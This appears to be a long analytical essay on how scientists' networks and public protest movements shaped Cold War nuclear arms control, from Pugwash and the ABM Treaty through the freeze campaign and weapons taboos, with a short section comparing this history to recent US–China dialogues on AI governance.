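Bohr in 1944 and the General Advisory Committee in 1949 gave advice that depended on how the Soviet Union would respond, but they had no way to find out. From the late 1950s, scientists tried to address this problem by meeting colleagues from the rival state, so that advisers in both capitals might come to recommend the same thing. These meetings were an early form of track-two dialogue, unofficial talks between experts from rival states, often with officials' knowledge. Political scientists call a network of experts an epistemic community if its members share causal beliefs and policy aims, and officials rely on their knowledge.

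### Haas and Adler on how ideas travel

Peter Haas (1992) gave the standard definition of an epistemic community in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Members of such a community, who need not be natural scientists, share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Their causal beliefs distinguish them from a lobby, because Haas expects them to withdraw from a debate if evidence contradicts those beliefs, whereas a lobby would look for a better argument.

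Officials need such experts when they don't understand the problem itself, such as how two nuclear arsenals would interact in a crisis. Without that understanding, guesses about a rival's intentions don't help much. Experts who can explain the problem also influence what officials see as their country's interests. If some of these experts get posts in ministries and international bodies, their views may outlast the politicians who first listened to them.

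Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, applied the idea to nuclear arms control and argued that a community of American strategists and scientists played a key role in creating it. Since no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, leaders had to base their expectations of one on theories and models. In Adler's account, experts develop an idea, officials at home adopt it, it spreads to the rival state, and institutions preserve it. The spread to the rival is the hardest step to prove, because the rival may sign the same treaty for different reasons.

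Haas did not think experts could override power. He drew on a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, which found that expert agreement mattered only in areas removed from political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, also complained that most of the research on expert communities covered groups of scientists and single cases, so it could easily have the selection bias that Carpenter found among campaigns.

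### Missile defence from Cambridge to Moscow

Around 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling and other American strategists, many of them at Harvard and MIT, argued that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, of which 200 would survive a surprise attack. A defence that can stop 200 warheads is nearly useless against a full attack, but it could stop all 200 warheads fired in retaliation. A government with such a defence might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Its rival would see the danger and build more missiles, or plan to fire sooner. This view, which became known as strategic stability, held that both countries are safer if neither can protect its population.

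Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, came to accept the argument. His analysts told him that the Soviet Union could cancel out an American missile defense by adding missiles, which would cost less than the defense.

The argument reached Soviet scientists mainly through the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both blocs first met in 1957. Jack Ruina of MIT and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, but found little agreement among the Soviet delegates. A smaller Soviet–American group, which the Harvard chemist Paul Doty helped run, kept discussing the subject.

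Soviet delegates needed the Communist Party's permission to attend. *The Paradox of State Strength* (Evangelista 1995) cites a letter of January 1960, found in the party's archive, in which Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash proposed a meeting to help settle technical disputes in the official test-ban talks. Three weeks later the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the party's Secretariat took up the matter in February. This control made it harder for the delegates to speak their minds, but it also meant that the leadership knew about the meetings and could ask what the Americans had said.

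McNamara put the argument against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it angrily. He thought defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not, and could not see why a government should promise to leave its people unprotected. That September, McNamara announced a limited American missile defence in a speech that mostly explained why a large one would be futile.

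Within four years the two governments had nearly reversed their positions. *What History Can Teach* (James Cameron, 2020) describes Soviet negotiators pressing for limits on missile defence while the Americans held out for limits on offensive missiles. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to address both. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed a year later, banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites. It also set up a standing commission where officials from both countries met to discuss compliance. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

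The order of events fits Adler's account very well, but Soviet leaders had also gained a simpler reason to change their minds. In August 1969 the US Senate had voted, by a margin of one, to fund a missile defence more advanced than anything the Soviets had. The Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles, so a ban on defences would now constrain the Americans more. Kosygin could have wanted the treaty without accepting any of Schelling's argument.

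Better evidence that Soviet experts had absorbed the argument comes from 1983, after President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a space-based missile shield. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026) that a new committee of Soviet scientists wrote an open letter asking their American colleagues whether they still opposed missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that works on nuclear policy, replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened.

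A letter like that could have been propaganda, since Moscow plainly wanted SDI stopped, but the committee's advice to its own government is harder to dismiss. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, led studies recommending that the Soviet Union rely on much cheaper countermeasures instead of building a copy of SDI. This advice went against a powerful domestic interest, because one of the heads of the Soviet missile industry had been proposing interceptors in orbit. It is less clear how much Americans influenced the advice. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who founded the committee, had developed high-powered lasers and had already taken part in official reviews that exposed the weaknesses of such systems, so he may have reached the same conclusion without them.

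### The test moratorium and the stations in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, he stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests. Reagan declined to join him, but Gorbachev kept extending the moratorium, and Soviet testing did not resume until February 1987.

Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. American scientists had been talking to Velikhov's circle for years without knowing how well connected it was. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who then chaired the Federation of American Scientists, says in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control Part 3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021) that his group hoped its Soviet counterparts were influential but "had never heard of Gorbachev".

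Evangelista concludes that this network had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. He interviewed Velikhov and Sagdeev and drew on party files and the memoirs of Gorbachev's aides. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, an interviewer's notes of a conversation with him, he says that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. His case therefore relies a good deal on the accounts of people who had reason to think well of their own part. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997), Velikhov takes some of the credit for an earlier Soviet moratorium, on testing anti-satellite weapons, which began in August 1983 after he spoke to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev.

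There is also written evidence about that earlier decision. The Soviet Union proposed a treaty on anti-satellite weapons at the United Nations in the same month, and Physics Today reported in 1989 that the draft borrowed a good deal from a model treaty by two American physicists, Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. It is hard to see how Soviet officials could have done this without contact of some kind. But the borrowing doesn't explain why they wanted a treaty, and Reagan's SDI speech five months earlier had given them an obvious motive.

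No such evidence ties the scientists to the nuclear test moratorium. Soviet leaders had their own precedent in Nikita Khrushchev's unilateral halt to testing in 1958, and the movement for a test ban had been making the case publicly for decades. The scientists' contribution is much clearer on verification, the issue that had blocked a complete ban in 1963. American opponents had claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern, while Soviet officials were deeply suspicious of the American demand for a large annual quota of inspections.

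Seismologists had found a partial answer to the cheating problem. Small explosions are easier to tell apart from earthquakes at higher frequencies than seismologists normally use to study earthquakes. In 1979 a Norwegian array recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake dominated the recording between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test appeared as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Instruments close to the test site would make small tests even easier to distinguish.

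According to von Hippel and colleagues, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental monitoring effort at a conference in Copenhagen two months into the moratorium. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), suggested that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run monitoring stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists were in Kazakhstan with their equipment by 9 July, and they set up three stations around the main Soviet test site.

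After resisting inspectors for decades, the Soviet government had let a private American group work beside its nuclear test site. Gorbachev could also use this to embarrass Reagan, so the publicity may have mattered as much as the seismology. But he could do so only because scientists had brought him a workable plan and the people and money to carry it out.

### Dropping the link to missile defence

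At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev insisted on a package that tied any missile cuts to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the planned US missile shield. The talks failed over this package, which Reagan complained was focused on "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative" in the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Soviet and American scientists had been arguing that cheap countermeasures could defeat a shield, so Moscow could accept missile cuts without first stopping SDI. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, made this argument at an international forum in Moscow in mid-February 1987.

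Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memo on 25 February. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls it the most powerful single argument for untying the package. Yakovlev argued mainly on political grounds, and the Archive found it surprising that he did not argue from Soviet security or SDI. He was also writing about a different group of Americans, a Council on Foreign Relations delegation that included Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance.

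Gorbachev raised the idea in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. According to the record from the National Security Archive, he worried that the Americans would gain time to develop SDI, then suggested that untying the package would "make an impression on the outside world". At the end of the month he offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The two leaders signed it that December, and it eliminated all Soviet and American land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Moscow kept the link for long-range missiles until 1989.

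The reason for the decision in the documents is political. The scientists' argument does not appear in Yakovlev's memo, where it would probably appear if it had been decisive. The scientists may still have mattered indirectly. Gorbachev's own experts had spent four years telling him that SDI would not leave his country defenceless. If he had still believed that it would, he could hardly have given up his main bargaining tool for good publicity. The scientists' work is therefore a plausible condition for the decision.

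### Hard to enter, quick to act

Evangelista's most useful idea is that outsiders have very few ways to reach decision-makers in a centralised state like the Soviet Union, but if they reach the top leader, the state can act at once. An open state like the United States offers many routes, through legislators, officials and newspapers, but also has many people who can block a change.

The monitoring agreement allows a nearly direct comparison of the two countries, because the same scientists took the same proposal to both. Foreign seismologists were on site in the Soviet Union less than two months after the agreement was signed. Soviet seismologists waited two years to work in Nevada, even though the NRDC's chairman had connections in the Reagan administration. Von Hippel and colleagues also report that Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer who had attended a workshop in Moscow, worked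 on a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986. The Senate took another six years to agree, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992.

Evangelista found that after 1989, as the Soviet political system opened up, arms control advocates became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them implemented. They no longer needed the Soviet leader's permission, but winning his support no longer ensured that a policy would be carried out. This is the paradox in his article's title, and it counts against the idea that persuasion simply gets easier as a society becomes freer.

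His argument also implies that much depends on who is in charge. The American and Soviet academies had been holding talks since 1981, but they achieved much less under the three Soviet leaders before Gorbachev, and scientists had not chosen him. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the book that grew out of this research, Evangelista says only that such networks "at times" played a crucial role, by supplying information and ideas to a closed society. This seems about right, and it resembles Meselson's experience in Washington, where the same argument failed for years until a new president ordered a review.

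### Superpower interests, money and multiple warheads

Cameron doubts that the governments were seeking strategic stability. He argues that American and Soviet leaders used arms control to protect their joint dominance. The 1963 test ban made it harder for West Germany to get a bomb, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did the same for many other states. Nixon wanted missile defence as a bargaining chip, but the one-vote margin in the Senate showed him how hard it would be to fund new weapons after Vietnam. By late 1970 he needed a foreign policy success, so the White House sped up the talks. He then told Congress that the agreements had "enhanced the security of both nations", though he privately shared many of his critics' doubts. He would probably have said this whether or not the strategists had convinced him.

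The 1972 agreements capped missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which supports Cameron's view. By the strategists' own reasoning, multiple-warhead missiles were at least as dangerous as missile defence. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. With three, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left, so striking first would bring a large advantage. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 independently aimed warheads by 1977, and Melvin Laird, the defense secretary who had wanted to get rid of germ weapons, insisted on such improvements. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers and neglected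 technology.

So the same experts applied the same theory to two weapons in the same negotiation, and governments acted on it for the weapon that had lost support in the Senate but ignored it for the one where the United States was ahead. Still, Cameron's account explains why both governments wanted an agreement better than it explains why they signed this one. Leaders looking for a diplomatic success could have limited many things, and a mutual promise to leave their own cities undefended is not an obvious choice, so they probably got the idea from the strategists.

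Experts on both sides can also use the same terms without agreeing. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) finds that each superpower used the language of strategic stability to justify its own aims in the talks that led to the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. He concludes that the final text reflected the American version of strategic stability, and that the United States had used the concept to shift the nuclear balance in its favour.

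Another objection is that Gorbachev retreated because the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued this in detail, and it explains the general direction of Soviet policy better than expert workshops do. But it is weaker at explaining particular decisions. Stopping nuclear tests saved little money, and economic weakness gave the government no reason to let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. The Soviet economy had also been stagnating well before 1985, and earlier leaders kept building weapons anyway.

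Financial incentives sometimes reinforced expert ideas. At a workshop in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had studied uranium markets, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The Soviet government was desperate for cash. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion over two decades. Neff was showing an official how to meet a need his government already had, so he did not have to change anyone's values.

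### Chinese and Western scientists on AI

Some people working on AI have tried to repeat this history. In 2019 Maas, a researcher on AI governance, compared military AI with nuclear weapons and concluded that organised communities of experts can bring about arms control. That year the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began unofficial talks on AI and security. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023. Its participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants cited Cold War scientific cooperation as a precedent and proposed red lines that included a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. The group met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in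 July 2025.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their published accounts of the meeting. It was the first limit the two leaders had jointly set on a military use of AI, and it followed five years of unofficial talks on closely related subjects.

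That sequence passes a hoop test, but it doesn't show that the unofficial dialogues led to the agreement. The United States had already committed to keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. The American and Chinese governments also held talks on AI in Geneva that month. Chinese leaders could therefore have heard the proposal directly from American diplomats. They also gave up very little by agreeing, since neither country was known to want a machine making that decision. The public evidence on the unofficial dialogues covers who met and what they signed, but it includes no Chinese counterpart to Yakovlev's memo, so nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether the scientists' arguments reached Xi or influenced him.

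The dialogues may still turn out to have mattered. Several of the Chinese participants have official connections, and the Western participants, much like von Hippel in 1984, are hoping that their counterparts have influence. If China resembles the Soviet Union in the way Evangelista describes, years without visible results would not show whether the effort was working or had failed.

The 2024 statement is also narrow, and it includes no definition of human control and no means of checking compliance. Maas argues that promises of human control are largely inadequate because many military uses of AI will remain prone to what sociologists call normal accidents, which are failures that arise from a system's complexity even when nobody does anything unusual. A president who makes the final decision could still be acting on a false warning from an AI system.

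The comparison with the 1980s is weakest on verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that either side could check. To tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, they measured neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent, and researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Experts do not yet agree on how the most serious dangers would arise, so they lack some of the shared causal beliefs that Haas thought an epistemic community needed.

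Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in this work and think arms control is currently unprepared for it. Official contacts have moved ahead anyway, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in autumn 2026. Meanwhile, the nuclear agreements that inspired the scientists' dialogues have been disappearing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

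## Public movements that raised the political cost of a policy

Private advisers and the scientists at Pugwash had to change what a leader believed, but a mass movement can change a policy that the leader still believes in, because the leader starts to lose votes, allies or support in the legislature by keeping it. The movement works by pressuring the leader, although campaigners first have to persuade a great many ordinary people.

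John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, weighed the political cost of nuclear tests in April 1958. According to a record published in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), he asked whether the country wanted to refine its weapons further "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States". Nobody had convinced him that the tests were useless, but he was worried about losing Japan, Germany and Britain as allies.

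Political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's 1991 doctoral thesis, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, identifies four ways public movements affect policy. They can threaten a president at the polls, break up the elite consensus behind him or change the majority in Congress, supply ideas that some officials find useful, and give foreign governments material to exploit in their own publicity. Pressure and persuasion often combine when officials take up a movement's ideas. For example, an official who already wants a test ban is more likely to win the argument if the president is also worried about protests.

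### Fallout and the moratorium of 1958

The movement against nuclear testing grew out of an accident in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 8 its designers had expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, even as its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance the body absorbs like calcium.

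In May 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling wrote an appeal for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear testing. He argued that every test would cause more children to be born with serious defects, and that control was still feasible while only three countries had the bomb. According to his Nobel lecture, *Science and Peace* (Pauling 1963), 11,021 scientists from 49 countries signed it. The National Library of Medicine puts the number at 9,235 when he presented the petition to the United Nations in January 1958, so some names probably came in later. President Dwight Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence". Pauling admitted that his estimates of the damage could easily be five times too high or too low.

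A group of scientists and other citizens in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them, and had more than 300,000 by 1969. Eisenhower announced a suspension of nuclear testing in August 1958, but the survey's laboratory did not start work until 1961, so its findings could only have influenced the later treaty. The Missouri Encyclopedia nonetheless suggests that the survey probably contributed to the suspension. In 1963 the survey reported that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951, and Eric Reiss, a doctor involved in the work, presented results to the Senate, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

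Eisenhower had worried about America's image since at least May 1954, when he told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he did not overrule the AEC until 1958, when two things changed. The Soviet Union stopped its own tests in March, which made continued American testing look worse. The same month, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, and that monitoring stations and inspections could police a ban. Protest and Soviet diplomacy had made testing more politically damaging, and Eisenhower's own scientists were telling him that the United States could safely stop.

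Eisenhower also seems to have believed in the policy. He told Lewis Strauss, the former AEC chairman, that the commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race. But Knopf (2018) points out in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that Eisenhower did not initially want to discuss testing. He preferred his own proposals, such as Atoms for Peace, and protest at home and abroad pushed a test ban to the top of the agenda.

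### Cousins, the missile crisis and the treaty

The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In 1962 nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over inspections of suspicious tremors. American officials wanted eight to ten a year, though Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev would accept two or three at most.

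Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, in 1957. *Looking Back*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Cousins became a go-between. In late 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to speak to Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Kennedy asked him to add that the United States wanted a test ban. Cousins talked to Khrushchev for more than three hours that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter solely about a test ban.

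By spring Khrushchev was angry. He had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections, believing this would satisfy Kennedy, but Kennedy then asked for more. Cousins returned in April 1963 and argued with him for six hours, until Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as "an honest misunderstanding" and said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace and supplied a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy delivered the speech at American University on 10 June, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. In July negotiators agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

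Wittner calls Cousins's role critical. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, also thinks historians have overlooked his role, but writes that Cousins played "only a small part". The evidence for his influence is strongest for the speech. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, said that the State Department would never have proposed it on its own. Cousins had little need to persuade either leader to seek a treaty, since both told him they wanted one. He had to convince each of them that the other meant it, and a trusted diplomat might have done that too.

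Kennedy also hoped that a ban would hold back China's bomb, while Khrushchev feared a West German one. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Seaborg, who chaired the AEC at the time, traces the trust between the two leaders to the peaceful end of the missile crisis. American protest is also a weak explanation for the timing, because Washington had already offered a ban that left out underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev turned the idea down until late spring 1963, so an explanation of the timing has to account for his change of mind. The movement helped keep a ban under discussion for six years, and it helped again at the end, when a citizens' committee organised by Cousins campaigned for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

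The treaty did not slow testing down. The table adds up the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| | Tests up to the end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 221 | 494 |
| All countries | 600 | 1,456 |

Between 1964 and 1970 the United States tested about 45 weapons a year, nearly twice its average for 1951 to 1958, but it tested them underground, where they released far less fallout. Burr and Montford cite an official study from 2001 that tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. Pauling regretted only that the governments had not accepted the same compromise earlier. By his count, the tests of 1961 and 1962 accounted for three quarters of the explosive power of all tests up to then.

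### The freeze campaign

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged American peace groups to call for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, instead of asking the United States to stop building them alone. She thought most Americans would support a joint halt. The campaign's organisers put their headquarters in St Louis, partly to avoid looking like an East Coast peace group.

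The nuclear freeze campaign grew very quickly, according to figures in Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York that June, and more than 2.3 million signed petitions. Ten states voted on the proposal that autumn and nine approved it. In 1982 and 1983 polls, about 72 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

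David Gergen, President Ronald Reagan's communications director, recalled that many administration officials saw the nuclear freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, ran an interdepartmental group that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it.

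The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 but passed one on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. The resolution called for American negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze but left them to decide "when and how" to achieve one, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). Reagan said he could not "responsibly support" it, as The Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983) reported, and the Republican Senate defeated a similar resolution. Three weeks after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to fund the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile, according to a note to Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 24 May. The House has 435 seats, so at least 82 members must have voted for both the freeze and the missile.

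### Reagan's diary in the autumn of 1983

Reagan's tone had begun to change in April 1982, when he said publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war and told those protesting against one, "I'm with you." That spring he also called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that he was trying, among other things, to weaken public support for a freeze.

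Reagan's diary shows that the television film *The Day After* upset him, but it shows no change of policy, although popular accounts often credit the film with changing him. The film showed a nuclear war destroying Lawrence, Kansas, and about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen it six weeks earlier. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he wrote that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. On 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda, which his administration would use to show "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

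The same entry contains better evidence of a change in his thinking. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to do it, though without being soft on them. Earlier that month NATO had held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and seems to have alarmed some Soviet officials. The diary doesn't name the exercise. According to the National Security Archive, McFarlane recalled in 2009 that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during his trip to Asia that month. But according to an official US history posted by the Archive, American intelligence did not have a full picture of that reaction at the time, which makes his account harder to accept. What McFarlane learned later may have influenced his memory. Either way, on 16 November Reagan discussed with his secretary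 of state, George Shultz, setting up a direct channel to Moscow outside the bureaucracy.

### Who changed American policy?

Wittner gives most of the credit to the movement. He emphasises Reagan's remark to Shultz that autumn that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Reagan's condition was political, but no poll or referendum was forcing him to propose abolition, which went much further than the freeze and horrified his advisers. Public pressure may explain why he wanted to act, but the idea of abolition came from his own dislike of nuclear weapons. Knopf similarly finds some evidence that the freeze campaign helped bring out Reagan's latent opposition to nuclear weapons.

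The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* offers a rival account, arguing that Reagan had worked out most of his conciliatory speech of January 1984 years earlier and had always meant to rebuild American strength before negotiating. This explains the tone of 1984 well, but the timing of the talks less well. Knopf found that the administration had wanted to delay negotiations until it had finished modernising its weapons, and that pressure from the freeze movement led it to negotiate earlier.

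Knopf also tested the general claim in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), using a statistical analysis with several variables to study when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. The analysis found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of US decisions to seek talks. However, protest tends to grow when people fear a war, and the same fear might lead a president to seek talks anyway. Knopf's case studies help with this problem, but they also limit the claim. He found that protest put arms control on the agenda but had little influence on the terms once serious bargaining began. He had joined the freeze protests as a student, so he had no obvious reason to play down their effect on the treaties.

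An Effective Altruism Forum post about protests against AI, by a writer who signs as Charlie, gives a much rougher estimate. He estimated that protest raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points, but that of the later treaties by only 5 to 15. These are personal judgements after a few hours' reading on each case. It still seems right that protest had less effect on the treaties, because the movement had faded by then. Reagan won re-election easily in 1984 against a party whose platform endorsed the freeze. Peterson, a historian of the campaign, criticises Wittner for overlooking its failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term.

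The Soviet leader changed in 1985. Archie Brown, an Oxford specialist on Mikhail Gorbachev, considers Gorbachev the most important factor in ending the Cold War, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reagan's Victory?*. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler 2018) calls Reagan his "minor, yet indispensable" partner. Wittner replies that the movement had converted Gorbachev too, and quotes him saying in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. But Gorbachev was speaking to an American newspaper, so he had good reason to say this even if it wasn't true. His moratorium on nuclear tests did match what the movement wanted, but it also served his government's effort to embarrass Reagan.

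### The cheapest way to give in

The 1963 treaty closely resembled a proposal made in January 1959 by John McCone, then AEC chairman and an opponent of a complete test ban. McCone wanted to go on testing, and suggested banning atmospheric tests but allowing underground ones until the two sides had settled the dispute over verification. Dulles thought this politically impossible at the time. The treaty gave the public relief from fallout and left the weapons laboratories with most of their work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only after the White House had accepted their conditions, which covered further testing and better monitoring. Many campaigners had seen action on fallout as a first step towards disarmament, but the treaty removed the part of the problem that frightened most people. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists the treaty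 among the reasons why so many campaigners, and the public, decided that the danger had passed.

The freeze campaign won concessions that were even easier for politicians to grant, such as a change of tone, an earlier start to talks and a resolution that left members of Congress free to vote for new missiles the same month.

At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's book, the commentator Riveles objected that policy-makers had wide latitude and could shape public opinion themselves. His example was the zero option of November 1981, in which Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles.

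Interviews and memoirs collected in Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* support that reading. Reagan said the proposal came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. Thomas Graham, an arms control official, recalled that the administration chose it because officials thought the Soviets would never accept it. Another official told a British activist that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

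Reagan's zero option required nothing of the United States as long as Moscow refused it, but he had proposed it publicly and could not easily withdraw it. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, had at first been wary of it because he feared the Soviets would accept. Gorbachev did accept in 1987, and both countries destroyed their intermediate-range missiles.

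## How weapons became taboo, and how strong the taboos are

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, credits the campaigners against nuclear testing with helping to create a widespread belief, rather than a signed agreement, that nobody may use nuclear weapons first. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) shows that many American leaders had expected the opposite. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them.

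If Tannenwald is right, campaigners influenced decisions that presidents made in secret during wars years later. But fear of retaliation or leaders' concern for their reputations could also explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

### How people set a weapon apart

A taboo is a belief about using a weapon, so a weapon going unused doesn't prove that a taboo exists. An army may, for example, have run out of bombs.

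For a taboo to form, people have to put the weapon in a category of its own, though armies usually treat a new weapon as a better version of an old one. The taboo also needs a bright line, so that any use counts as a breach, because it is much easier to tell whether someone has set off a nuclear weapon than whether the explosion was disproportionate. Each war in which nobody crosses the line makes it harder to cross in the next, since a leader would be ending a long record of restraint. Even if the original reasons for restraint had nothing to do with morality, the habit can turn into an obligation. Eventually breaking the rule becomes shameful, and leaders come to see restraint as part of what makes their country civilised.

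### Poison gas

Chemical weapons went through this process first, much of it by accident. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed yet, and delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that the ban mattered a great deal later because negotiators could present each new ban as a restatement of an old one. The 1899 ban did not prevent gas attacks in the First World War. Germany, which began them with lethal chlorine, argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

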